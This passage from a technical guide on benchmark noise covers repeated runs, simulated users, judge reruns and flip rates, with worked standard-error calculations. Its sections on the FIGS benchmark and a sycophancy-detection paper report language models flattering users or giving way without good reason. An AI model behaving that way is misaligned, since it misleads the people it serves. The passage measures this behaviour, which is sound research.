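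Researchers who test a model through a company's API can't choose the kernels, and their other controls are weak. OpenAI describes its seed parameter as a best effort and provides a "fingerprint" that changes when the company updates its serving configuration, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, says the company has marked the parameter as deprecated in its older chat interface and left it out of the newer one. Anthropic's guide says temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. For most commercial models, the practical way to measure generation noise is to run the benchmark several times.

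### Temperature also changes the score

Lowering the temperature changes what the benchmark measures, even if it reduces noise. A model's true average score at temperature 0 can be higher or lower than its true average at temperature 1.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks, using 16 to 128 sampled replies per question. The models were from 2024 and included GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Greedy decoding usually scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling. The standard deviation between sampled runs was 3.6 points, so generation noise can't explain the gap. The exception was AlpacaEval 2, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests, where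 Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 26.8% with greedy decoding to 29.2% with sampling.

The setting can also affect which model scores higher. Arena-Hard contains 500 technical requests, and its score is a model's win rate against a baseline model.

| Arena-Hard win rate | Greedy | Average of 16 sampled runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 23.7% | 16.1% | 0.87 points |
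| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 18.4% | 0.71 points |

The greedy scores are a tie, although Song and colleagues present the result as a change in ranking. Llama-3-8B's 2.3-point lead under sampling is much larger than the generation noise. The standard error of a 16-run average is a quarter of the standard deviation between runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.28 points for the difference between the two models. This doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of the 500 requests.

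Results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users, partly support MT-Bench's choice of temperatures. Llama-3-8B scored 42.2 on creative tasks with greedy decoding and 42.4 with sampling, but its coding score fell from 24.1 to 16.0 with sampling. Yi-1.5-6B showed the same pattern. But Qwen2-7B's creative score also fell with sampling, from 39.6 to 31.4, so a temperature of 0.7 for writing may lower some models' scores more than others'.

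Song and colleagues also report the gap between the best and worst runs. For Llama-3-8B, it was 13.4 points over 128 runs of GSM8K and 2.7 points over 16 runs of Arena-Hard. The gap tends to widen with more runs, so the two benchmarks can be compared by their standard deviations (2.5 and 0.7 points) but not by these gaps.

### Splitting the variance in two

Repeated runs make it possible to separate generation noise from dialogue sampling noise. Write the score of run j on dialogue i as

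Yᵢⱼ = μ + dᵢ + gᵢⱼ

Here μ is the model's true average over all suitable dialogues, dᵢ is how far its long-run average on dialogue i lies above or below μ, and gᵢⱼ is the deviation of one particular run. By definition, the deviations g average zero on every dialogue, so they are uncorrelated with d and the total variance is the sum of B, the dialogue variance (of d), and W, the generation variance (of g). Averaging k independent runs divides W by k but leaves dᵢ unchanged, which gives the formula from the previous section:

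standard error = √[(B + W / k) / n]

To estimate W, take the variance of the k scores on each dialogue, dividing by k − 1, and average it over the dialogues. Because a judge scores each new reply, this estimate also includes the judge's inconsistency. To estimate B, take the variance of the dialogue averages and subtract W / k. Wang tested the subtraction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. For the difference between two models, estimates of B without the subtraction were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

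Many papers report only the standard deviation of the benchmark score over a few runs, which measures the noise between runs much less precisely than the variance within each dialogue does. If the dialogues are all about equally noisy, a variance calculated from five benchmark scores has a relative standard error of about 71%. Calculating the variance within each of 80 dialogues over the same five runs, then averaging the results, reduces this to about 8%.

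Averaging over runs helps more when W is large relative to B. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimated B at 1.53 and W at 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Leaving the judge's noise aside, one run of 80 dialogues has a standard error of √(1.80 / 80), or 0.150. Averaging ten runs reduces it to √(1.557 / 80), or 0.140, a cut of only 7%. A single run of 93 dialogues would reduce it as much, without the 800 conversations that ten runs require. If W were four times B, averaging ten runs would cut the standard error by 47%, as much as increasing the benchmark from 80 to 286 dialogues.

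| Runs | Cut in standard error, B = 1.53 and W = 0.27 | Cut in standard error, W = 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 7% | 47% |
| No limit | 8% | 55% |

Generation noise alone would give the benchmark score a standard deviation of √(0.27 / 80), or 0.058, across reruns of the same model. A paper that used this spread as its standard error would understate the uncertainty about the model's score on other dialogues by a factor of 2.6.

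For pass/fail results, lowering the temperature or fixing the seed tends to move variance from W to B without reducing the total. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing every dialogue. Then B is 0 and W is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the researcher fixes the seed and replies become fully reproducible, about 70% of the dialogues always pass and 30% always fail, so B is 0.21 and W is 0. A single run is equally uncertain in both cases, but more runs help only if the seed isn't fixed, in which case ten runs would cut the standard error by 68%. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Generation noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and dialogue noise was larger at 0.2, with about the same total. This happens because pass/fail results with a pass rate of p always have a total variance of p(1 − p). The pass rate doesn't fix the variance of ratings from 1 to 10 in this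 way, so a lower temperature may reduce their total variance.

### What a paired comparison removes

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many models and tests, and found that generation noise is usually larger than dialogue noise in paired comparisons, which look at the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. The MT-Bench figures, where B is almost six times W, don't contradict this because they describe one model at a time.

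Pairing removes the difficulty that the two models share. If a dialogue is hard for both, both scores drop and the difference stays about the same. The models' random draws are independent, so pairing can't cancel them. If both models have the same B and W, and their long-run dialogue scores have correlation r, then

variance of the difference on one dialogue = 2B(1 − r) + 2W

As r approaches 1, the dialogue part shrinks towards zero and the generation part stays at 2W. With the MT-Bench values for Qwen 2.5 7B standing in for both models, the formula gives:

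| Correlation r | Dialogue variance | Generation variance | Cut in standard error from ten runs of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.06 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 26% |
| 0.956 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 47% |

The last row has the four-to-one ratio that Wang found on MATH500, where the standard error from generation noise was about twice that from the choice of problems. On the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from generation noise was about six times that from the choice of tasks for two versions of a model that shared a starting checkpoint. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

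Wang's tests also start with more generation noise. They all score answers as right or wrong, and Wang finds that generation noise tends to be the larger part at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. In the statistical model that fits the data well, a single model's variance splits evenly, with B and W both equal to p(1 − p) / 2. Any positive correlation between two such models makes generation noise the larger part of the paired variance. With the MT-Bench values, the correlation has to exceed 0.82 for generation noise to be the larger part.

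Zhu and colleagues estimated the variances for each model separately, so it is not yet known whether pairs of models reach that level on MT-Bench. The answer will also depend on the models. If the generation variance is zero, as Zhu and colleagues estimated for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, extra runs would not help at any correlation.

Researchers can check r in their own data, but generation noise lowers the correlation between two single runs to r × B / (B + W). With the values above, B / (B + W) is 0.85, so a single-run correlation of 0.70 corresponds to an r of 0.82.

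## Conversations that branch: simulated users and later turns

A change in a model's first reply alters the context for every later reply. When a simulated user responds to the model, the user's messages change too.

### How a small difference spreads

In Laban and colleagues' snowball problem, the model may respond to the opening question by asking how many snowballs Jay needs, and the user will then probably give the target of 60. If the model guesses an answer instead, the user may next say that Jay makes 20 an hour. The two conversations then contain different facts, and one includes a wrong guess. They can also differ in length, because a conversation ends as soon as the model gives the right answer.

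An early guess can cause errors several turns later because models tend to rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B began by describing four irrelevant pastries. It kept revising these assumptions as real information arrived, and ended by giving the calories for one kind of muffin when the user wanted the total.

MT-Bench's scripted second message limits this effect. If the model writes a different post about Hawaii in the first turn, it has different text to rewrite in the second, but the request stays the same. A simulated user adds random variation, and its messages also depend on the model's replies, which can amplify differences between those replies.

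Even small chances of a change add up over several turns. Xin and colleagues found that 37% of Llama-3.1-70B's replies changed with server load at temperature 0. If every reply in a five-turn conversation had that chance of changing, about 10% of repeated conversations (0.63⁵) would match throughout. This assumes that the user always responds to the same text in the same way.

Different text doesn't have to mean a different result. The law of total variance can split the run-to-run variance W at any point in the conversation:

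W = variance of the expected score given the conversation so far + average variance of the score from there on

Suppose a model guesses in half of its first replies and asks a question in the other half. It eventually solves the problem 40% of the time after a guess and 80% of the time after a question. Its overall success rate is 60%, so W is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Although the first reply affects every later turn, it explains only 0.2² = 0.04 of this variance, or a sixth. Later events account for the other 0.20. Researchers can measure this split by saving conversations after the first turn and generating several continuations of each.

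### The temperature experiment

Laban and colleagues tested whether a lower temperature makes multi-turn results more consistent. They took ten instructions from each of four tasks (writing code, querying databases, calling software tools and solving math problems) and ran each instruction 20 times per condition. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and set the simulated user's temperature separately from the model's.

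For each instruction, they calculated the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the 20 scores, then averaged the gaps over the 40 instructions.

| Condition | GPT-4o at temperature 1 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| One piece at a time, user at temperature 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
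| One piece at a time, user at temperature 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

With the original instruction in one message, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap by 84%. When the instruction was spread over several turns and the simulated user was at temperature 1, the same change cut the gap by only 22%, and GPT-4o-mini didn't become more consistent. Rewriting the instructions as separate pieces can't explain this, because listing all the pieces in one message gave results close to those for the original instruction.

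Each run scored either 0 or 100 on these tasks, so an instruction's gap depends only on how many runs succeeded. With 20 runs and the usual interpolation between percentiles, the gap is 100 for 3 to 17 successes, 10 for 2 or 18, and 0 otherwise. An average gap of 41.0 therefore means that GPT-4o had clearly mixed results on about 16 of the 40 instructions, and 31.8 means about 12. With the original instruction in one message, the number of such instructions fell from about seven to about one.

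The multi-turn improvement thus amounts to about four instructions, too few to measure it precisely. The contrast at temperature 0, about one mixed instruction against twelve, is much clearer. But part of it comes from difficulty, because a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. In the main experiment, GPT-4o solved 93% of these four kinds of task when it received the original instruction and 59% when the information arrived in pieces.

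With the model at temperature 0, lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 51.0 to 30.5 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 31.8 to 29.7 for GPT-4o. Even with the simulated user and the model both at temperature 0, each model still had mixed results on 11 or 12 instructions.

The benchmark score can vary by much less than the 41-point gap on individual instructions. If 16 of the 40 instructions were coin flips and the rest always gave the same result, the average would have a run-to-run standard deviation of √(16 × 0.25) / 40, or 5 points. With 400 instructions and the same proportion of coin flips, it would be 1.6 points.

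### Reruns of a sycophancy test

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, examined the same problem with newer models. Their benchmark tests whether a model agrees with or flatters users without good reason (sycophancy) and whether it acknowledges the feelings they share. DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays a user who follows a plan but adapts it to the model's replies over five turns. GLM-5.3-Flash then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4, where 2 or more is a failure.

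The researchers ran 200 scenarios three times with each of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Half the scenarios tested sycophancy and half tested acknowledgement. Gemini 3.8 Flash then compared pairs of transcripts from the same scenario and model. It classified only 2% of the 1,797 pairs as essentially the same conversation. In 38% of the sycophancy pairs, the model's relevant behaviour differed. For example, it held its position in one run and gave way in the other. In another 35%, the conversations took different paths but the relevant behaviour was the same.

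Pairs in which the model's behaviour differed usually diverged early, at message 4.2 of 10 on average, with a median of 3. The third message is the simulated user's first reply to the model. Gemini attributed the divergence to the simulated user in 69% of pairs, to the model under test in 21%, and to both in 10%.

Those percentages are based on a language model's reading of finished transcripts, so they don't measure how much of the variance in scores comes from the simulated user. A user message may differ because the model's previous reply was different, and we can't tell from the transcripts what the user would have written after an identical reply. Divergence also only weakly predicted whether the judge's pass/fail verdicts would differ. For sycophancy, they differed in 37% of the pairs with different behaviour and 25% of the other pairs.

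The verdicts themselves give a better measure of the noise. If a model fails a scenario with probability p, three independent runs agree with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

The run-to-run variance W is the average of p(1 − p). With three runs per scenario, its estimate is one third of the share of scenarios with mixed verdicts. Depending on the model, between 49% and 62% of sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict in all three runs, which puts W between 0.13 and 0.17. The total variance of a pass/fail result can't exceed 0.25, so W is more than half of it.

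For 100 scenarios, √(W / 100) gives a standard deviation of 3.6 to 4.1 points in the overall failure rate, so the highest and lowest of three runs should typically differ by 6 or 7 points. The observed differences were 3 to 5 points, and the three models ranked in the same order in every run. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 2 points for the full set of 390 sycophancy scenarios.

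### When differences cancel and when they decide the result

If each dialogue varies independently between runs, some go better than before and others go worse, so the differences cancel out in the benchmark average. Within a single dialogue, the scoring rule determines how much these differences affect its score.

In *FIGS*, the worst episode in a conversation determines the score, and a later hedge or apology doesn't raise it. If each of five replies had an independent 13% chance of a failure, half of all conversations would fail (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50), and the pass/fail verdict would have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the score were instead the share of good replies, its standard deviation would be √(0.13 × 0.87 / 5), or 0.15. Later turns matter a great deal under the worst-episode rule, since more than half of the sycophancy failures that the judge quoted were in the last two replies and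 only 6% were in the first.

When conversations are marked pass or fail, a small difference in score can change the result. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 38 multi-turn consultations three times each, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the judge. The models under test ran at temperature 0, but the simulated user ran at 0.7 to make its behaviour more varied. When Claude Opus 4.6 was also the model under test, it passed 34 consultations at least once but only 26 all three times. Its average score was 79.6%, close to the pass mark of 75%.

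Ye and colleagues report that scores varied much less between runs than between models, with a median standard deviation of 1.2 points. That figure comes from 161 tasks in which models work with software services. The multi-turn set has fewer than a quarter as many tasks, so each one changes its pass rate by 2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 passed exactly one more consultation all three times than either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

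Long conversations can also produce stable scores. Zhu and colleagues found low generation variance on MindEval, despite its ten turns with a simulated patient. Its judge rates each conversation as a whole, so two sessions can take different paths and still earn similar scores, whereas a pass/fail test of the final answer allows no intermediate scores.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits variation partly by scripting the assistant in some chat tasks. The model under test plays a person with particular traits, such as a vegan who asks for dinner ideas while the assistant keeps suggesting animal products. The script removes randomness from the assistant's side of the conversation, and ordinary code makes 78.5% of the benchmark's checks. The large number of tasks reduces variation even more. With 2,460 independent tasks, the highest pass rate in the study, 84.7%, would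 have a run-to-run standard deviation of at most √(0.847 × 0.153 / 2,460), or 0.7 points.

### How many runs are enough?

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) tests whether models can use software tools to order food, book restaurants and arrange travel for a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1. To decide how many runs to use, the team repeatedly drew k runs from a set of 32, averaged their scores, and measured the squared error against the average of all 32. Using four runs instead of one reduced the error by 77.5%. The team judged that eight would add little, and chose four.

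The shape of that curve follows from the method. When k runs are drawn without replacement from 32, the expected squared error is

(S² / k) × (1 − k / 32)

where S² is the variance of the 32 scores. S² cancels when two values of k are compared, so four runs always reduce the error by 77.4%, whether scores vary by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Eight runs reduce it by 90.3%, leaving less than half the error that remains after four. The curve therefore can't show that four runs are enough. That depends on the size of S² and on the differences the benchmark needs to detect.

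The main results allow a rough estimate of the noise. OpenAI's o3 passed 30.0% of its runs on the 100 hardest tasks, which combine several services. In four runs of each task, it passed 61 tasks at least once and 6 all four times. A Beta distribution of task success rates with parameters 0.78 and 1.82 reproduces all three figures almost exactly. Under that distribution, the variance between tasks is B = 0.058 and the variance between runs of the same task is W = 0.152.

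| Runs per task | Standard error of o3's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points |
| 8 | 2.8 points |
| No limit | 2.4 points |

Four runs cut the standard error by about a third, whereas ten runs of Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench cut it by only 7%. The estimate supports the team's choice of four runs for measuring performance on similar tasks, because eight runs would lower the standard error by only another 0.3 points. For performance on the fixed set of 100 tasks, only W contributes to the standard error, which falls from 1.9 points with four runs to 1.4 with eight.

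### Changing the simulated user

The standard error from a single run, s / √n, already includes the simulated user's randomness, because the user makes new random choices in every dialogue. It doesn't measure how the result would change if a different language model played the user.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by running the same 200 scenarios with three simulated users. Sycophancy rates were about the same for all three, but failures to acknowledge feelings were much more common when GPT-6 Astra played the user.

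| Model under test | Sycophancy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Sycophancy, GPT-6 Astra as user | Acknowledgement failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Acknowledgement failures, GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 72% | 40% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57% | 64% | 10% | 31% |

GPT-6 Astra repeated vulnerable feelings across turns and raised the personal stakes, which gave the models more chances to respond coldly. The increase of 21 to 25 points is several times the run-to-run noise, and rerunning the benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash would not have revealed it. The increase was similar for all three models, so their order stayed the same. With a third simulated user, Gemma-4-26B, the increases varied more, at 8, 14 and 2 points, but the order still did not change.

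Ye and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the judge in their consultations, using Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 instead. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored highest of the three models tested, leading by 5.3 or 2.6 points, compared with 2.6 originally. Because they changed the user and the judge together, opposite effects from the two could have cancelled out.

Mistakes by the simulated user also create bias if they mostly hurt the model under test. In a sample of 76 failed criteria from Claude Opus 4.1's runs on *VitaBench*, 9.2% were due to the simulated user's mistakes. *VitaBench* relies on repeated runs to mitigate the problem, but repetition doesn't remove this bias. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

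### A comparison from tool use

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The model's scores on the 95 tasks ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The researchers note that both the model and the evaluation vary. In every run, GPT-4.1-mini writes new marking criteria for each task and then applies them.

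A range of 18.9 points looks alarming, but 95 independent pass/fail tasks would produce nearly as much. The standard deviation is largest when every task has the same chance of success, which gives

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

The range of 23 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.9 standard deviations, or 18 points here. Random marking criteria don't change this limit as long as they vary separately for each task.

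The observed 5.4 points is above the maximum of 4.7, but a standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is itself uncertain. The usual test multiplies the ratio of the variances by the number of runs minus one:

22 × 5.4² / 4.73² = 28.7

This statistic is below 33.9, the value it would exceed only 5% of the time if the tasks were independent, so the 23 runs don't establish an excess. They don't rule one out either, because if the true standard deviation were 5.4, an experiment of this size would detect the difference from 4.7 only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 170 runs.

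The test is also lenient because real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers the standard deviation expected from independent tasks. If difficulty accounted for more than about 15% of the total variance, the expected standard deviation would fall below 4.35 points and the excess would be statistically significant. The fit to o3's results on *VitaBench* put that share at 28%, so an excess on LiveMCPBench is plausible. Such an excess would mean that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that stopped working for an hour. Pass/fail results for each task across the 23 runs would settle the question by showing how much variation to expect from independent tasks.

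In *FIGS*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also failed to acknowledge feelings at different rates across its three runs: 11%, 15% and 22% of scenarios, a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. If the scenarios were independent, the expected standard deviation at that average rate would be at most 3.7 points. The test statistic is 4.6, below the cut-off of 6.0, so these three runs don't establish more variation than independent scenarios would produce either.

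## Rerunning the same judge

When a judge scores the same saved replies twice, any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the judge. This makes the judge's noise the easiest to isolate, and measuring it requires no new conversations.

### The procedure

1. Run the model through the benchmark once and save every reply.
2. Have the judge score each saved item R times with the same judge version, instructions, settings and order of replies. In MT-Bench, an item is one turn.
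3. For each item, calculate the variance of its R ratings, dividing by R − 1. Average these variances over all items and call the result J.
4. If the judge picks winners instead of giving ratings, calculate the flip rate, which measures how often its verdict changes.
5. Calculate the benchmark score for each rerun and take the standard deviation of the R scores.

If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the standard deviation in step 5 should be close to √(J / N), where N is the number of ratings. With only a few reruns, the formula is more precise than the direct calculation because it uses every item, but it leaves out anything that shifts all the scores in a rerun up or down together.

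J also helps separate judge noise from generation noise, which a fresh run mixes together. Subtracting J / 2 from W, the variance between runs of a two-turn dialogue, leaves the generation noise.

### Two definitions of flip rate

Suppose a judge compares the same two replies ten times and picks A seven times and B three times. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of reruns that disagree. Ten reruns form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree, so the flip rate is 47%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of reruns that differ from the most common verdict, which is 30%. With a 9–1 split, the two rates are 20% and 10%.

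The first definition estimates the chance that two scorings disagree, and its average doesn't depend on the number of reruns. The second tends to be too low when there are few reruns, because one verdict usually gets ahead by luck. If a judge's verdict is a coin flip, the second definition gives 38% on average with ten reruns and 44% with fifty.

### Ten reruns at temperature 0

Ayyagari tested four judges on saved replies from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge scored every reply ten times at temperature 0. MT-Bench gives ratings instead of verdicts, so Ayyagari checked which of two models was rated higher on the same turn. A flip is any change in the leader between two reruns, including from a lead to a tie.

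| Judge | MT-Bench, first turns | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.2% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 3.6% | not completed |

All four judges ran on the same Google cloud platform, so some of their differences may come from how the platform serves each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, and its rates might differ at the usual setting.

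The judges saw each second-turn reply without the first turn, so in the Hawaii dialogue a judge would have to rate the rewritten post without seeing the original. Flips were more common here, at 7.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 5.4% on first turns. The first-turn figures are a better guide to ordinary MT-Bench scoring, where the judge sees the whole dialogue.

A judge's flip rate doesn't determine how stable its ranking is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar flip rates on Arena-Hard. With Gemini as the judge, the same three models ranked highest in every rerun, but with Sonnet, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of reruns. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never changed a verdict, produced a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

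### Reruns at higher temperatures

Judges are usually much less consistent when they sample their answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge 761 pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times each at temperature 0.6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.27 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 0.51 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B, all well below the usual threshold of 0.8.

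Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times on 61.3% of the pairs. On the other 38.7%, at least one verdict differed from the other two, so at least two of the three possible pairings of runs disagreed. Its flip rate by Ayyagari's definition was therefore at least 38.7% × 2/3, or about 26%.

Judges are much more consistent on the same benchmark at temperature 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench. But a consistent judge can still be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, and also the strongest preference for replies in one position.

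Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 pairs of replies, 50 times per pair at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

A small part of the drop comes from using fewer trials, since Yagubyan's definition gives lower rates with ten trials than with fifty. The order of the two replies also varied randomly between trials, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position rather than chance. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 pairs.

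*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar effect for ratings. A judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's average scores tracked the replies' known levels of sycophancy equally well at all three temperatures, but those levels were far apart, which made the replies easy to rank.

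### Why close calls flip more often

A judge's verdict flips when noise in its scoring outweighs the difference between two replies. We can model the difference the judge measures as normally distributed across repeated scorings.

| True difference, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of the less likely verdict | Chance that two scorings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
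| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A typical benchmark includes many comparisons with large differences in quality, which lower the average flip rate. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Even among these, a minority of pairs accounted for most of the flips. At temperature 1, the median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%. Yagubyan estimates a "noise budget" by applying the overall average of 13.6% to a whole benchmark, which would overstate the number of flips if the benchmark has fewer close pairs.

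Selecting items after seeing their verdicts raises the disagreement rate further. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons. Among those comparisons, 39.6% of rerun pairs disagreed, compared with 4.9% among all comparisons. Part of that increase comes from the selection itself, because a single dissenting verdict in ten already makes 20% of an item's rerun pairs disagree.

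### Why most flips cancel in an average

At a flip rate of 5%, as Ayyagari defines it, about four of 80 pairwise verdicts would differ between two scorings. If all four flipped in favour of the same model, its win rate would rise by 5 percentage points. But flips can go either way, so the typical net change is √4 = 2 verdicts, or 2.5 points.

More generally, if the judge picks A with probability p, two scorings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of a single verdict. With n comparisons and an average flip rate f, judge reruns therefore give the win rate a standard deviation of

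√(f / 2n)

For f = 5% and n = 80, that is 1.8 points. The total standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 5.6 points, mostly from the choice of dialogues. (If some flips are between a win and a tie, which counts as half a win, the judge's contribution is smaller.)

One of Ayyagari's results fits this formula well. On the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Llama-4-Maverick a win rate of 39.6% and Llama-3.3-70B a win rate of 39.3% against the same baseline. At a flip rate of 5.3%, rerunning the judge gives the difference between two models a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If the true lead is 0.3 points, the order should reverse in about 36% of reruns, and it reversed in 4 of 10.

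The same cancellation happens with ratings from 1 to 10. When Yagubyan's judges rated the same reply repeatedly at temperature 1, their ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. For an average of MT-Bench's 160 ratings, this gives a standard error of 0.60 / √160, or 0.047. The standard error of the difference between two models is 0.067, which is larger than the 0.04 gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 in 2023.

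At temperature 0, the noise is smaller but easy to underestimate. Ayyagari reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of first turns had an average standard deviation of 0.11 per item. Only 11.4% of the items varied at all, so their standard deviations averaged 0.11 / 0.114, or 0.96. The average variance J is then at least 0.114 × 0.96², or about 0.106, and the benchmark score has a standard deviation of at least √(0.106 / 160), or 0.026. Dividing 0.11 by √160 gives 0.009, about a third of that, because it uses the average standard deviation instead of the average variance.

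These calculations assume independent errors, so they don't cover an update that makes the judge stricter on every reply. Reruns within one hour would probably miss such a change. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a model under test gave the same result in 9 of 10 runs at temperature 0 on one day, then the opposite result in all three runs six days later. Judges run on the same kind of service, so spreading reruns over several days is safer.

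### When repeated scoring is worth the cost

For a single model's score, repeated scoring usually adds little precision. In the earlier example, the standard deviation across dialogue scores was 1.8, which is a variance of 3.24. Suppose each rating has a judge variance of 0.36. Each dialogue's score averages two ratings, so the judge contributes 0.18 of the 3.24. Scoring every reply five times reduces that contribution to 0.036 but cuts the standard error by only 2%. Adding four dialogues would have about the same effect and require 8 extra ratings instead of 640.

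Repeated scoring is more useful in a paired comparison of two similar models, where the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the remaining noise. With the MT-Bench variances for Qwen 2.5 7B and the same judge variance, five scorings cut the standard error of the difference by 4% if the models' long-run dialogue scores are uncorrelated, and by 15% if their correlation is 0.956. New runs would also reduce generation noise, but they require new replies.

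Repeated scoring also helps when each verdict matters individually, as in a safety test that a model must pass before release, because a majority vote is more stable than a single scoring. If the judge picks A 70% of the time, a majority of three picks A 78% of the time, and a majority of 11 picks A 92% of the time. If the judge picks A only 55% of the time, even a majority of 11 picks A only 63% of the time.

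In Yagubyan's data at temperature 1, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took three trials on average, and 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable pairs, even 90% took 15 trials. To save trials, an evaluator can score every item a few times and add more scorings only where the verdicts disagree. But five matching verdicts don't prove that an item is stable. If one outcome appears in none of five reruns, the Wilson interval for its true probability still runs from 0 to 43%.

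Averaging the verdicts gives a better benchmark score than taking a majority vote on each dialogue, because majority voting exaggerates small preferences. If a judge has a 60% probability of preferring model A on every dialogue, A's average win rate is 60%. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts on each dialogue raises it to 75%, even though the replies and the judge are the same.

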